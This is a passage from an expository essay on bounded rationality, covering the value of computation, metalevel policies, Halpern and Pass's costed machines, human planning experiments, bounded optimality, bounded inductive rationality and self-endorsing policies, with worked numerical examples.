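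*Learning to select computations* (2017) follows Russell and Wefald in defining the *value of a computation* as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it runs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the penalty for all the computations this involves. Stopping has a value of 0, so the agent stops once no computation has a positive value.

### Solving the bet on a digit

Suppose the agent faces the parity bet again, with the same stakes of 10, but each step of the calculation costs 1 and has a 0.3 chance of completing it. Unlike the agent that didn't know whether its problem was easy or hard, this one learns nothing from a failed step, so its chance of finishing on the next step stays at 0.3.

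*Backward induction* finds the best policy by starting at the last step and working back. With no steps left and no result, the agent can only guess or decline, and both are worth 0. With one step left, calculating reduces the payoff by 1 and wins 10 with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 2. With two steps left, a failed calculation leaves the agent with one step, which we have just valued.

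| Steps left | Value of calculating | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3.4 = 4.38 | 0 |

The agent should therefore calculate until it gets a result or runs out of steps, then bet on the result if it has one. With no limit on steps, the value rises to 2 / 0.3, or about 6.67. If a step costs more than 3, its cost exceeds its expected winnings, so the agent should not start. At 3.1, for example, one step is worth −0.1 and two are worth −0.17.

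Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of calculations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. Knowing the digit is worth 10 here, so when c is 1, the agent should run at most ten calculations on average. With no limit on the number of calculations, it runs about 3.3 on average.

The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues also show that an agent can be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. In the bet with unlimited steps, the agent has spent the whole value of the prize after ten failures, which happens about 3% of the time. It should still take an eleventh step, because that step costs 1 and has an expected gain of 3, regardless of what the agent has already spent.

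### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

Backward induction takes a lot of computation when there are many states, so Russell and Wefald suggested the *myopic policy*, which values each calculation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This gives the right answer in the bet on a digit, because a step is worth taking on its own whenever the cost is below 3.

In other problems, it takes more than one result to change the agent's choice. Suppose a game-playing program is choosing between two moves. Its belief state puts the first move's winning rate at exactly 70% and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for the second. The program can simulate games that start with the second move. After s wins and f losses, its estimate of that move's winning rate is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

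One simulated win raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. The program will choose the familiar move whatever the first simulation shows, so the myopic policy assigns the simulation no value and stops. But two wins would raise the estimate to 3/4. Two wins occur with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and switching moves then gains 0.05, so the expected gain is about 0.0167. A program that simulates a second game only after winning the first runs 1.5 simulations on average. Subtracting 0.001 for each simulation leaves an expected net gain of about 0.0152.

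Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy calculates wherever the myopic policy does, so the myopic policy can stop too early but never too late. They also prove that stopping is optimal in a state if the myopic policy stops there and in every state the agent could reach from it. For a choice between one known option and one unknown one, this limits the best policy to λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where λ is the known option's winning rate. In the example the limit is 207. The program needs 21,736 entries, one for each combination of wins and losses up to that limit, far fewer than the 26 billion for a list of ten rounded credences.

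The best calculation to run can depend on the whole belief state. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, the first of three options is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, with even odds in each case. The third has a known value. The agent can check the true value of either uncertain option, but each check reduces its payoff by 0.2. If the third option is worth 0, checking the first option has an expected value of 1.05, against 1.01 for checking the second. If the third is worth 1, checking the second is better, at 1.20 against about 1.14. The agent's beliefs about the first two options are the same in both cases, so a policy that scored each option using only beliefs about that option would rank the two checks the same way both times and choose wrongly in one case.

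Simulating an action also differs from trying it. Programs that play the board game Go have often chosen their simulations with rules designed for *bandit problems*, in which a gambler repeatedly picks a slot machine and keeps the winnings. A gambler should avoid machines that look bad, but simulating a blunder takes a program no more computation than simulating a good move. Bandit rules also include no criterion for when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues' rules, which estimate the value of each simulation, did better than a standard bandit rule both in single decisions and in Go.

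### Charging for a machine

In another approach, the agent chooses an entire program and loses utility for the computation the program uses. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, introduce this approach with an example in which an agent is asked whether a number is prime. The agent gets $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. Most people would pass unless the answer was obvious.

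The objects of choice are Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computer programs. Each machine M takes the agent's information t as input and returns an action. It also has a complexity, which can stand for its running time, the memory it uses, its length, or even the difficulty of thinking of it. The expected utility of M is

Σ P(s, t) × u(s, t, M's output, M's complexity),

where the sum covers all states of the world s and all inputs t.

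In one version of the problem, the numbers are below 2⁴⁰. A correct answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and the agent loses 10 if the machine takes more than 2²⁰ steps, so a late correct answer is worth 0. Suppose the agent is sure that a machine always answers correctly but gives it a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. The expected value of running it is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0, or about 6.7, which is more than passing is worth, so the agent should run it. The agent should pass immediately only if the chance of finishing in time is below 10%.

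Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) point out in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* that once the number is fixed, the best machine just prints the right answer and halts, like the winning fixed response in the parity bet. One way to represent the agent's uncertainty is to have it choose the machine before it sees the number. The other is to include impossible states, as Pettigrew does, in which a composite number is prime or a machine halts at a step where it doesn't actually halt.

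We can describe the bet on a digit in the same terms. Let Mₖ be the machine that calculates for up to k steps, bets on the result if there is one, and otherwise declines. If each step reduces the payoff by 1, M₁, M₂ and M₃ are worth 2, 3.4 and 4.38. The best of them does what backward induction recommends. A machine maps inputs to actions, so it resembles an observation policy with a penalty for computation, and the beliefs it forms along the way are hidden. A metalevel process makes those beliefs explicit, so we can ask whether stopping was right at each one. The machine model is more flexible in another way, because it can penalize memory use or program length as well as time.

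A model can also penalize randomizing, which earlier examples did not. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose all three moves with equal probability. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) subtracts 2 from a player's payoff for using a machine that randomizes and 1 for using one that doesn't. Against a randomizing opponent, always playing rock does just as well before the penalty and has a smaller penalty, so neither player should randomize. But if neither does, at least one of them could do better by switching moves, so the game has no equilibrium.

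Counting computation against an agent's score can make some apparent biases reasonable. Suppose an agent has to guess a random bit, scores 1 for a correct guess, and can read a series of signals that are each correct 70% of the time. If reading a signal lowers its score by 0.1, the agent should read only one. Two agents given the same signals in different orders could then reach opposite conclusions. Halpern and Pass similarly explain why older Harvard professors, who already had a health plan, joined a new one much less often than new professors did. Someone with a tolerable plan has less to gain from studying the alternatives.

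Their example of a locked safe shows how much a belief about calculation can matter. A secret number lies in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits tells the agent nothing about the secret, so by the usual measure they are worthless. But knowing them reduces the combinations the agent might have to try from about a trillion to about a million. A belief list that covered only the secret would leave out this reduction.

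### People who pay to look ahead

Psychologists have used metalevel processes to predict how people plan. Because nobody can watch another person think, the experiments make people click to get each piece of information. As *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* explains, this separates what people choose to do from how they decide to do it.

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources*, ran the most thorough test. In their first experiment, participants moved a cartoon spider through a web in three steps and collected the points at each location. Each of the 16 locations was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability. Participants had to click a location to see its value, and each click caused a three-second delay. They could click only locations next to the start or to one they had already revealed,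 and could move the spider whenever they liked. They played 25 rounds and received a bonus based on their points.

The belief state is the pattern of values revealed so far. There are more than four billion patterns, but a computer can still find the best policy by backward induction for any cost per click. The researchers compared this policy with the myopic policy, random clicking and three search methods. Best-first search looks along the route that currently seems most promising, breadth-first search looks at all nearby locations before distant ones, and depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying another. They combined each search method with up to four rules of thumb, such as stopping once a route is good enough, to make 48 heuristic models.

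Each model allowed for random errors and had adjustable parameters, which for the optimal and myopic models included the cost of a click. Callaway and colleagues fitted each model to some of a participant's rounds and tested its predictions on the others.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Task | Model that best predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | Large values anywhere in the web | Optimal |
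| 2 | 298 | Large values early, anywhere or late on each route | Optimal for early and late, best-first for anywhere |
| 3 | 291 | As in 2, but with clicks allowed on any location | Optimal in all three cases |
| 4 | 93 | A road trip with unknown hotel prices | Optimal, with an added bias towards looking ahead in order |

In the first experiment, participants earned 0.92 points per round less than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. The optimal model predicted the group's clicks best, but it was the best model for only 45 individual participants, compared with 41 for best-first search and 9 for other models. Best-first search is close to optimal in this web, so the two are hard to tell apart. The second experiment separates them better. People looked at nearby locations first when the large values came early in a route, and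 went straight to the end when the large values came late, as the optimal policy does.

People also departed from the best policy in consistent ways. They tended to stop when one route was well ahead of the next best, but this lead affected their decisions less than half as strongly as it should have. When they could click anywhere, they preferred to work outwards from the start. In the version where large values could appear anywhere, 92% of their clicks followed this order, compared with 76% for the optimal model. In the road-trip task, breadth-first search predicted people's behaviour better than the optimal model did, unless the researchers added this preference to the models.

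These results are good evidence that people adjust their planning to what they have found out so far and to what further planning costs. They can't show that a policy should take beliefs rather than observations as its input. A value that appears on the screen after a click is an observation, so a policy over histories of clicks and values would describe the same behaviour equally well. The experiments use clicking as a stand-in for thinking, and Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that moving the process onto a screen may change it. Everything the participant has revealed also stays on the screen, whereas a chess player can forget a line or misjudge it. The definition of a policy is a choice about how to describe an agent, so no experiment could refute it. These experiments do show that researchers can compute and test a belief policy for a problem with billions of states.

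### Choosing cheaper beliefs

In a metalevel process, the agent decides how much to calculate but always draws the right conclusions from the results. *Control when confidence is costly* (Olivos Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2024) studies an agent that can also save effort by reasoning less accurately.

The agent tries to keep a moving object near a target, as a hummingbird does when it hovers at a flower. It gets only noisy readings of the object's position. In the standard version of this problem, the agent can treat estimation and action separately. It estimates the position as accurately as it can, then acts as if the estimate were true. Engineers call this the *separation principle*, and it makes the problem easy to solve.

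Olivos Castillo and colleagues penalize the agent for confidence, in addition to penalizing it for being away from the target and for moving. They measure confidence as the number of bits of information the agent's estimate carries about the true position, and justify the penalty by the number of electrical pulses a brain would need to represent the estimate. If everything else stays fixed, halving the typical error of the estimate takes one more bit.

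The separation principle then fails, because the accuracy worth having in an estimate depends on how the agent will use it. When the penalty on confidence is high enough, the optimum switches abruptly from a policy with accurate inference to a family of equally good policies with inaccurate inference. Under each of these, the agent misjudges how stable the world is and makes up for its errors with stronger movements.

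This model needs two sets of probabilities. The agent updates its beliefs with a deliberately false set, but its whole strategy is scored with the true set. In our terms, the false set produces the belief state the policy takes as input, and the true set supplies the scoring state. The model also optimizes the inference and the policy together, so evaluating only the function from beliefs to actions misses part of what makes the strategy good. Strong movements, for example, would be wasteful if the agent's estimates were accurate.

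### Deciding how to decide

A metalevel policy is meant to keep an agent from thinking too much, but finding the best one takes thought. In the first experiment with the spider, revealing all 16 values would have taken 48 seconds, while working out the best order to reveal them in meant considering billions of belief states. If the agent also has to decide whether that work is worthwhile, it has a third problem, and deciding whether to work on that one is a fourth. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, counts this regress among the paradoxes of the subject. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, considers whether it is a reason to doubt that optimizing is always rational.

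An exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an agent three options: turn left, turn right, or work out which is better and then do it. If working it out lowers utility, one of the first two options must be better than the third, because it leads to the same turn without that loss. An omniscient agent already knows which turn is better, so it never has to decide whether to think further. For a bounded agent, the third option can be best, and the agent then has to decide how much thinking to do.

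In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) concludes that limited agents can consistently be modelled as optimizers. Such a model seems inconsistent because it assumes that an agent too limited to find the best act can still find the best procedure for choosing one. Adding a procedure for choosing the procedure only moves the inconsistency up a level. Lipman shows that continuing this regress beyond every finite level produces a model of how all the agent's options look to it, including every way of improving its view of them. Within that model, the agent must choose what looks best, since any way of acting on doubts about its view is already among the options.

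Lipman's result answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't give the agent a way to find the policy. The option that looks best to the agent may also be a poor one, because the result concerns how the agent perceives its options, not their actual value.

Halpern and Pass don't reduce a player's utility for working out which machine is best. They say this suits players with enough experience to know how all the machines behave. They also note that we can reduce utility for searching for a new machine or switching to it. A player who already has a reasonable machine may then do best to keep it, even if a slightly better one exists.

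Someone other than the agent can also do the search in advance. Suppose that, for the program that compares a familiar move with an unknown one, working out each of the table's 21,736 entries carries the same penalty as a simulation, 0.001. The total penalty is then about 21.7. The best policy gains at least 0.0152 per decision, so making the table is not worthwhile for a single decision, but it is if the designer expects the program to face more than about 1,430 of them. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) likewise focuses on the design of the agent's program rather than on the agent's deliberations.

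A learning process can take the place of a designer, as evolution may have done for animals. But the participants in the spider experiments did well with only 25 rounds to learn a policy for four billion belief states, and Callaway and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how people could learn so fast. The obvious explanation, that people used the myopic policy, fits poorly because that policy did badly at both earning points and predicting what people did.

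The designer who writes the table also has to decide how carefully to estimate the chance that a calculation will finish, and at some point accepts an estimate without asking whether a better one would be worth the effort. This may not matter much in practice. *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning* (Farquhar, 2004) tested approximations that need little computation on sliding-tile puzzles and on finding routes across a grid. Better ways of choosing an action from incomplete results helped most, while better rules for directing the search and for stopping it brought smaller gains.

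A policy prepared in advance works only if the agent's later problems resemble the ones the designer or the learning process prepared for. When the agent meets an unfamiliar kind of problem, it has to judge for itself how much to think about it, and making that judgement uses some of the limited time it has for thinking.

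## Judging whether a belief policy is a good one

Suppose an agent's policy for the parity bet is to calculate for at most two steps, bet on the result if it gets one, and otherwise decline. The stakes are 10, and each step costs 1 and has a 0.3 chance of finishing the calculation. Both steps fail, so the agent declines. A third step would have shown that the digit is even, and the agent would have won 10.

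When the agent stopped, its credence that the digit was even was 0.5, so by its own beliefs betting was no better than declining. That would be enough to judge a logically omniscient agent's choice, but a bounded agent may have worked out its credences badly. Its act can then be the best one by its own beliefs and still be a poor choice, as when the robot stopped in the wrong place because it trusted its coffee sensor too much.

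The agent's beliefs may also fail to rank its options at all. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that we can't expect probability estimates made with limited computation to obey the laws of probability, because obeying those laws also takes computation. Russell and Wefald raised this problem in 1991, but later theories, including Halpern and Pass's, still have the agent assign probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations.

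According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, theories of rationality that try to accommodate cognitive limits either add to the usual standard or use those limits to show that agents can't meet it. Researchers who want a standard that bounded agents can meet have proposed judging an agent by its program, its long-run results, its attitude toward its own policy, or how it revises.

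### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian start from what a designer can control. The traditional approach looks for the best function from histories of observations to actions. If the designer gives each possible environment E a probability p(E), the value of a function f is

V(f) = Σ p(E) × (utility if the agent follows f in E),

and a perfectly rational agent follows the f with the highest value. The function specifies what the agent does at every moment, including doing nothing while it thinks. Often no program can follow the best function, because it can't work out the best action before the next observation arrives. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

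Russell and Subramanian therefore maximize over programs instead of functions. An agent is *bounded optimal* if its program has the highest value of all the programs its machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of these has the best expected result in tournament chess, although nobody knows which. Some program can always meet this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the same machine can run.

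At each step, the machine takes the program's internal state and a new observation, and produces a new internal state and an action. The program therefore includes both the belief policy and the inference that supplies its beliefs, and the standard applies to the two together. The beliefs don't have to be accurate or coherent. If a false belief leads to better actions than any alternative feasible on the machine, the program should have it.

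The main example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. It must act when the next letter arrives, using the best reading it has by then. It can run several neural networks in turn, and the slower ones are more accurate. Suppose a fast network takes 2 seconds and is right 50% of the time, and a slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 80% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

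| Program | Probability of a correct reading in time |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Slow network only | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Fast network, then slow network | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.46 |

Running a quick network before a more accurate one is best because the machine then has a rough answer ready if the next letter comes early. If it knew the arrival time, it should run only the most accurate network that could finish by then. In Russell and Subramanian's simulations with 40 networks, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware when six letters arrived per minute.

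A designer can provably find the best sequence efficiently for several kinds of random deadline, and small errors in the networks provably have a limited effect. If each trained network is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a network's accuracy is within 0.01, the sequence is very likely to be within 0.04 of the best.

A weaker version of the standard lets the program run on a faster machine. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. This is useful when the designer doesn't know the deadline. The program can run the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. A machine four times as fast makes up for the repetition, because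 the earlier attempts at most double the total time and the first deadline long enough for the task is less than twice as long as necessary.

Checking whether a program is bounded optimal requires comparing it with every other program the machine could run. Russell and Subramanian do this only for very simple agents, and expect the strict standard to be hard to meet when there are many more possible programs. The comparison also depends on which environments the designer considers. If the only environment is a bet on one particular digit, the best program is again the fixed response that wins. The designer's probabilities are a scoring state, which may also be badly worked out.

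Demski and Garrabrant object to a related definition of intelligence, in which a super-intelligent designer looks at reality from outside and chooses an agent to place in it. The agent itself can't take this outside view, so bounded optimality is useful to a designer comparing programs but of little use to the agent in judging itself.

### Promises and tests over many choices

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) judge an infinite sequence of choices instead of a program. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get (between 0 and 1), and chooses an option. The theory doesn't specify what rewards the other options would have given, so the agent doesn't have to reason about what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

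The theory compares the agent with a set of *hypotheses*, such as all programs with a certain limit on their running time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** Let eₜ be the agent's estimate in round t and rₜ its reward. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must have no positive limit as T grows, so that any excess eventually becomes negligible.
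- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by taking the options it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over these tests, of the reward minus the promise. The record must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the higher promise.

An agent could meet the requirement on overestimation by estimating 0 for every choice. Coverage prevents this by requiring the agent to have evidence against any hypothesis that keeps predicting more than the agent estimates.

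Suppose the agent can take a sure amount, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, or receive the value of a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. It can't predict the digits better than chance, and we assume its choice of when to test a hypothesis is unrelated to them. At first, it usually takes the sure amount, estimates its reward correctly, and earns 0.5 on average.

Two hypotheses always recommend the digit, one with a promised payoff of 0.45 and the other with 0.6. Both payoffs are higher than the agent expects when the sure amount is 0.3. The agent tests the hypotheses in four of these rounds.

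| Test | Digit | Record of the modest hypothesis | Record of the boastful hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

Over many tests, the modest hypothesis gains an average of 0.05 per test and the boastful one loses 0.10, though four tests are too few to show this. The agent can keep rejecting the boastful hypothesis but not the modest one, so it must raise its estimate to at least 0.45 in all but finitely many of the rounds with a sure amount of 0.3. The same argument applies to promises of 0.49 and 0.499, so in the limit, the estimate must be at least 0.5.

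Another hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that reward. The promise always holds, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.7 in the rounds where the sure amount is 0.7. The estimates then average at least 0.6. Since the agent can't overestimate in the long run, its rewards must also average at least 0.6. Without predicting the digits, the agent can achieve this only by choosing the digit when the sure amount is 0.3 and the sure amount when it is 0.7, in nearly every round.

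An agent that tests several programs and follows the one with the highest average reward may follow the wrong one, because some rounds offer better options than others. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives the number it picks. A program that always picks the largest number could look worse than one that often picks badly if the agent tested it only in rounds where every number was small. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each reward with a promise made for that round.

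"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" proves that agents meeting its criterion exist by constructing one from an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's option and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money and can't win. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so even one with a poor record gets further chances.

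The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, so it would fail the coverage requirement.

The main theorems concern the agent's average reward in the long run.

| Situation | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|
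| One option has a minimum payoff that is easy to calculate | At least that minimum |
| One option has a random payoff with a mean that is easy to calculate | At least that mean |
| One option's payoffs are fixed, but the agent can't predict them better than their mean | At least that mean |
| A game against another agent of this kind | At least the most it could guarantee with a single fixed action |

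When the minimum or mean changes from round to round, the guarantee applies to its average over the rounds. Bets on digits of π, which calculation could in principle settle, fall under the theorem about unpredictable payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. The theorem on games also shows that almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than 1 can be the long-run result for some pair of these agents. Some pairs cooperate nearly all the time and get 3 each. But other pairs could take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each, so the theorem doesn't imply that two such agents will cooperate.

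Boundedly rational inductive agents can also handle problems that an omniscient agent can't. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5, or an option that gives 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 in this problem and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would always prefer the option it knew it wouldn't take. A boundedly rational inductive agent takes the 0.5 in nearly every round, because a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct.

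Oesterheld and colleagues note that designing a bounded-optimal agent is generally hard, whereas their construction works for a wide range of hypotheses. But their standard guarantees sensible behaviour only in the long run, so an agent can meet it even if it loses its first million bets. The theory also doesn't specify how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* similarly notes that the theory of logical inductors doesn't provide effective estimates of how much computation a task will need.

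### Policies an agent would not replace

An agent can also judge its policy by asking whether it would rather have a different one. Demski and colleagues study when an agent will keep its way of deciding because it does not want to change it. In their terms, an agent at one moment *trusts* itself at another if it would not prefer to modify that other self. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier selves trust later ones to keep those properties.

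In this formalism, a policy assigns an action to each observation, which includes the agent's memory and any other persistent internal state. Some actions are self-modifications, which replace entries elsewhere in the policy. Each self-modification has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so. Every policy π therefore has an *effective policy*, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

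The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once by its prior. It assumes *policy fairness*, which means that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[U | the agent follows π₁] = E[U | the agent follows π₂].

The effective policy of a self-modifying policy achieves whatever the self-modifying policy does, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. They want results that satisfy the *Vingean principle*, according to which an agent should be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do.

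The next case is therefore an agent that chooses each entry of its policy separately, still using its prior. This agent needs a further condition: if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The example with the red and green buttons violates this condition. An agent that expects to choose red twice would gain by changing both choices but lose by changing only one, so it would like to rewrite its other entry.

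Demski and colleagues call this condition bold and unjustifiable, because it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. A more detailed theorem replaces it with several narrower assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one other entry and can't force further self-modifications.
- A self-modification is worth the same as its harmless counterpart would be if the other entry already had the new action.
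- The agent knows that it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, though not which action that will be.
- The action that is best for another entry on its own is also part of the best pair of actions for the two entries.
- The agent expects at least as much from "whatever action turns out to be best" as from the best action it can name.

Under these assumptions, the agent again never strictly prefers to modify itself. The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A bounded player often can't estimate this until they have found the move.

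None of these theorems covers a policy that takes a bounded reasoner's full belief state as input. Counting memory as an observation lets the policy respond to stored results, but the proofs still rely on well-behaved expectations, including expectations about the agent's own expectations. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on a logical inductor would allow a similar result. One condition is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. Another is that an agent confident that something is true of every number should be as confident that it is true of any particular number, even when the sentence saying so is too long for the agent to have considered.

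Policy fairness is also harder to satisfy when time spent thinking counts against an agent. Two programs can take the same actions in the world even though one calculates for much longer. An agent could then prefer to replace a slow procedure with a fast one that behaves identically. We can avoid this by counting each calculation as an action, as in a metalevel decision process, so the two programs no longer behave identically.

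Even a complete theorem of this kind would not show that the policy was good. For example, an agent that is certain its alarm never works will endorse a policy of ignoring it, even if the alarm does work. An agent may also fail to foresee situations its later self will face, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that the earlier self then doesn't know enough to make all the decisions.

Self-endorsement can conflict with bounded inductive rationality. Suppose the predictor repeats the counterfactual mugging with a fair coin forever and shows the agent each toss. An agent that chooses its whole policy before the tosses will pay after every tails and will not want to change this policy. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, a hypothesis that recommends refusing after tails and promises a reward of 0 is always right, so the agent must estimate its reward as at least 0 after nearly every tails.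 It must also estimate 10,000 after nearly every heads, because another hypothesis can promise this and be right. But the agent loses 100 after each tails, so it overestimates its reward by an average of 50 per round. Rescaling the amounts to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't change the argument. The conflict arises because Oesterheld and colleagues want the agent to get the highest reward in the current round, while the agent follows the policy it preferred before the toss.

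### Judging only how the agent revises

On another view, we can't expect a bounded agent to make any single decision correctly, for almost any meaning of "correctly". It may not have worked out the relevant facts, or it may not have learned how to respond to them. We can expect it only to improve over time, as long as no mistake ends the process. We should therefore judge the rule it uses to change its beliefs and its policy.

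Judging a belief policy involves comparing the agent's earlier and later performance to see whether it corrects its mistakes. Logical inductors are an example for beliefs, since their criterion applies to the whole sequence of prices, and one day's prices alone can't violate it. Bounded inductive rationality is the closest equivalent for choices, since it also allows any finite number of mistakes.

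The view fits what we know about learning. A chess beginner who loses a queen has made a bad move, but a teacher who wants to know whether the beginner thinks well will look at the next twenty games. The view also draws attention to how an agent came to be in its position, which a description of a single choice usually leaves out. An agent's past learning may explain why it considers some options and overlooks others.

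The main objection to judging a belief policy by its long-run guarantees is that many agents don't live long enough for the guarantees to apply. A cat learns a limited amount in its short life, yet long before people knew about evolution, they could see that cats pursue goals and that some of their leaps are better than others. We may also need to know what makes a single choice good before we can say what a learning process should produce. Defenders of long-run guarantees can reply that cats don't get everything right the first time and that their abilities came from evolution, which is itself a kind of learning process. But this reply doesn't help someone who has to make a single irreversible decision.

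Pettigrew's condition for irrationality, by contrast, applies to single choices, but is a very weak test for choices about calculation. Stopping a calculation would almost never count as irrational under it, because there is nearly always a possible world in which the next step fails and the agent's effort is wasted.

### Four verdicts on one refusal

The agent that declined the parity bet after two failed steps might have been in any of three situations. It might have had a deadline that left no time for a third step. It might have had no deadline and known that each further step still had a 0.3 chance of success. Or it might have had no deadline but wrongly believed that the chance fell to 0.05 after two failures.

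| Standard | Deadline after two steps | No deadline, chance known | No deadline, chance misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Passes | Passes once, fails as a habit | Passes once, fails as a habit |
| Self-endorsement | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Revision only | No verdict on the refusal | No verdict on the refusal | No verdict on the refusal |

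To apply bounded optimality, suppose the designer considers many such bets, with even and odd digits equally likely. If the deadline allows only two steps, the agent's program is worth 3.4 on average, and no program on the machine does better. Without a deadline, a program that continues until it gets a result is worth about 6.67, so the agent's program is not the best. The agent's beliefs about its chances don't affect whether its program is bounded optimal.

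A single refusal doesn't violate bounded inductive rationality. Whether always stopping after two steps violates it depends on whether any hypothesis can take a third. With rewards rescaled so that losing is worth 0, declining 0.5 and winning 1, such a hypothesis can promise 1 whenever its third step succeeds, and the promise will always hold. The third step succeeds in about 15% of rounds (0.49 × 0.3). An agent that declines in all of these rounds must either reject a reliable hypothesis or overestimate its own reward. If the deadline prevents every hypothesis from taking a third step, always stopping after two is acceptable.

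The two standards also disagree if each step carries a penalty of 4. The penalty is more than the 3 a step is expected to win, so the bounded-optimal program never calculates. But the rewards in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory come from the option the agent chooses, and don't include a penalty for thinking unless we add it. Without the penalty, a hypothesis that calculates still earns more than one that declines, and the agent has to match it.

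Whether an agent endorses its own policy depends on what it believes. If it knows the chance is still 0.3, it would want to add a third step, which raises the policy's value from 3.4 to 4.38. If it thinks the chance has fallen to 0.05, a third step seems to be worth −1 + 0.05 × 10 = −0.5, so the agent endorses its current policy even though that policy forgoes about half of what it could win.

Someone who judges a policy only by how it revises beliefs would look at what the agent does after the refusal. In the case of the misjudged chance, feedback about the digit would tell the agent that betting on even would have won, but not how often a third step succeeds. If the agent always stops after two steps, it never gets evidence against its estimate of 0.05, so even a perfect rule for responding to evidence would leave the mistake in place. The agent also needs a reason to try what it currently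 thinks is a bad idea. Oesterheld and colleagues' coverage requirement gives it one, because a program that takes the third step will keep predicting a higher reward than the agent expects until the agent tests it.
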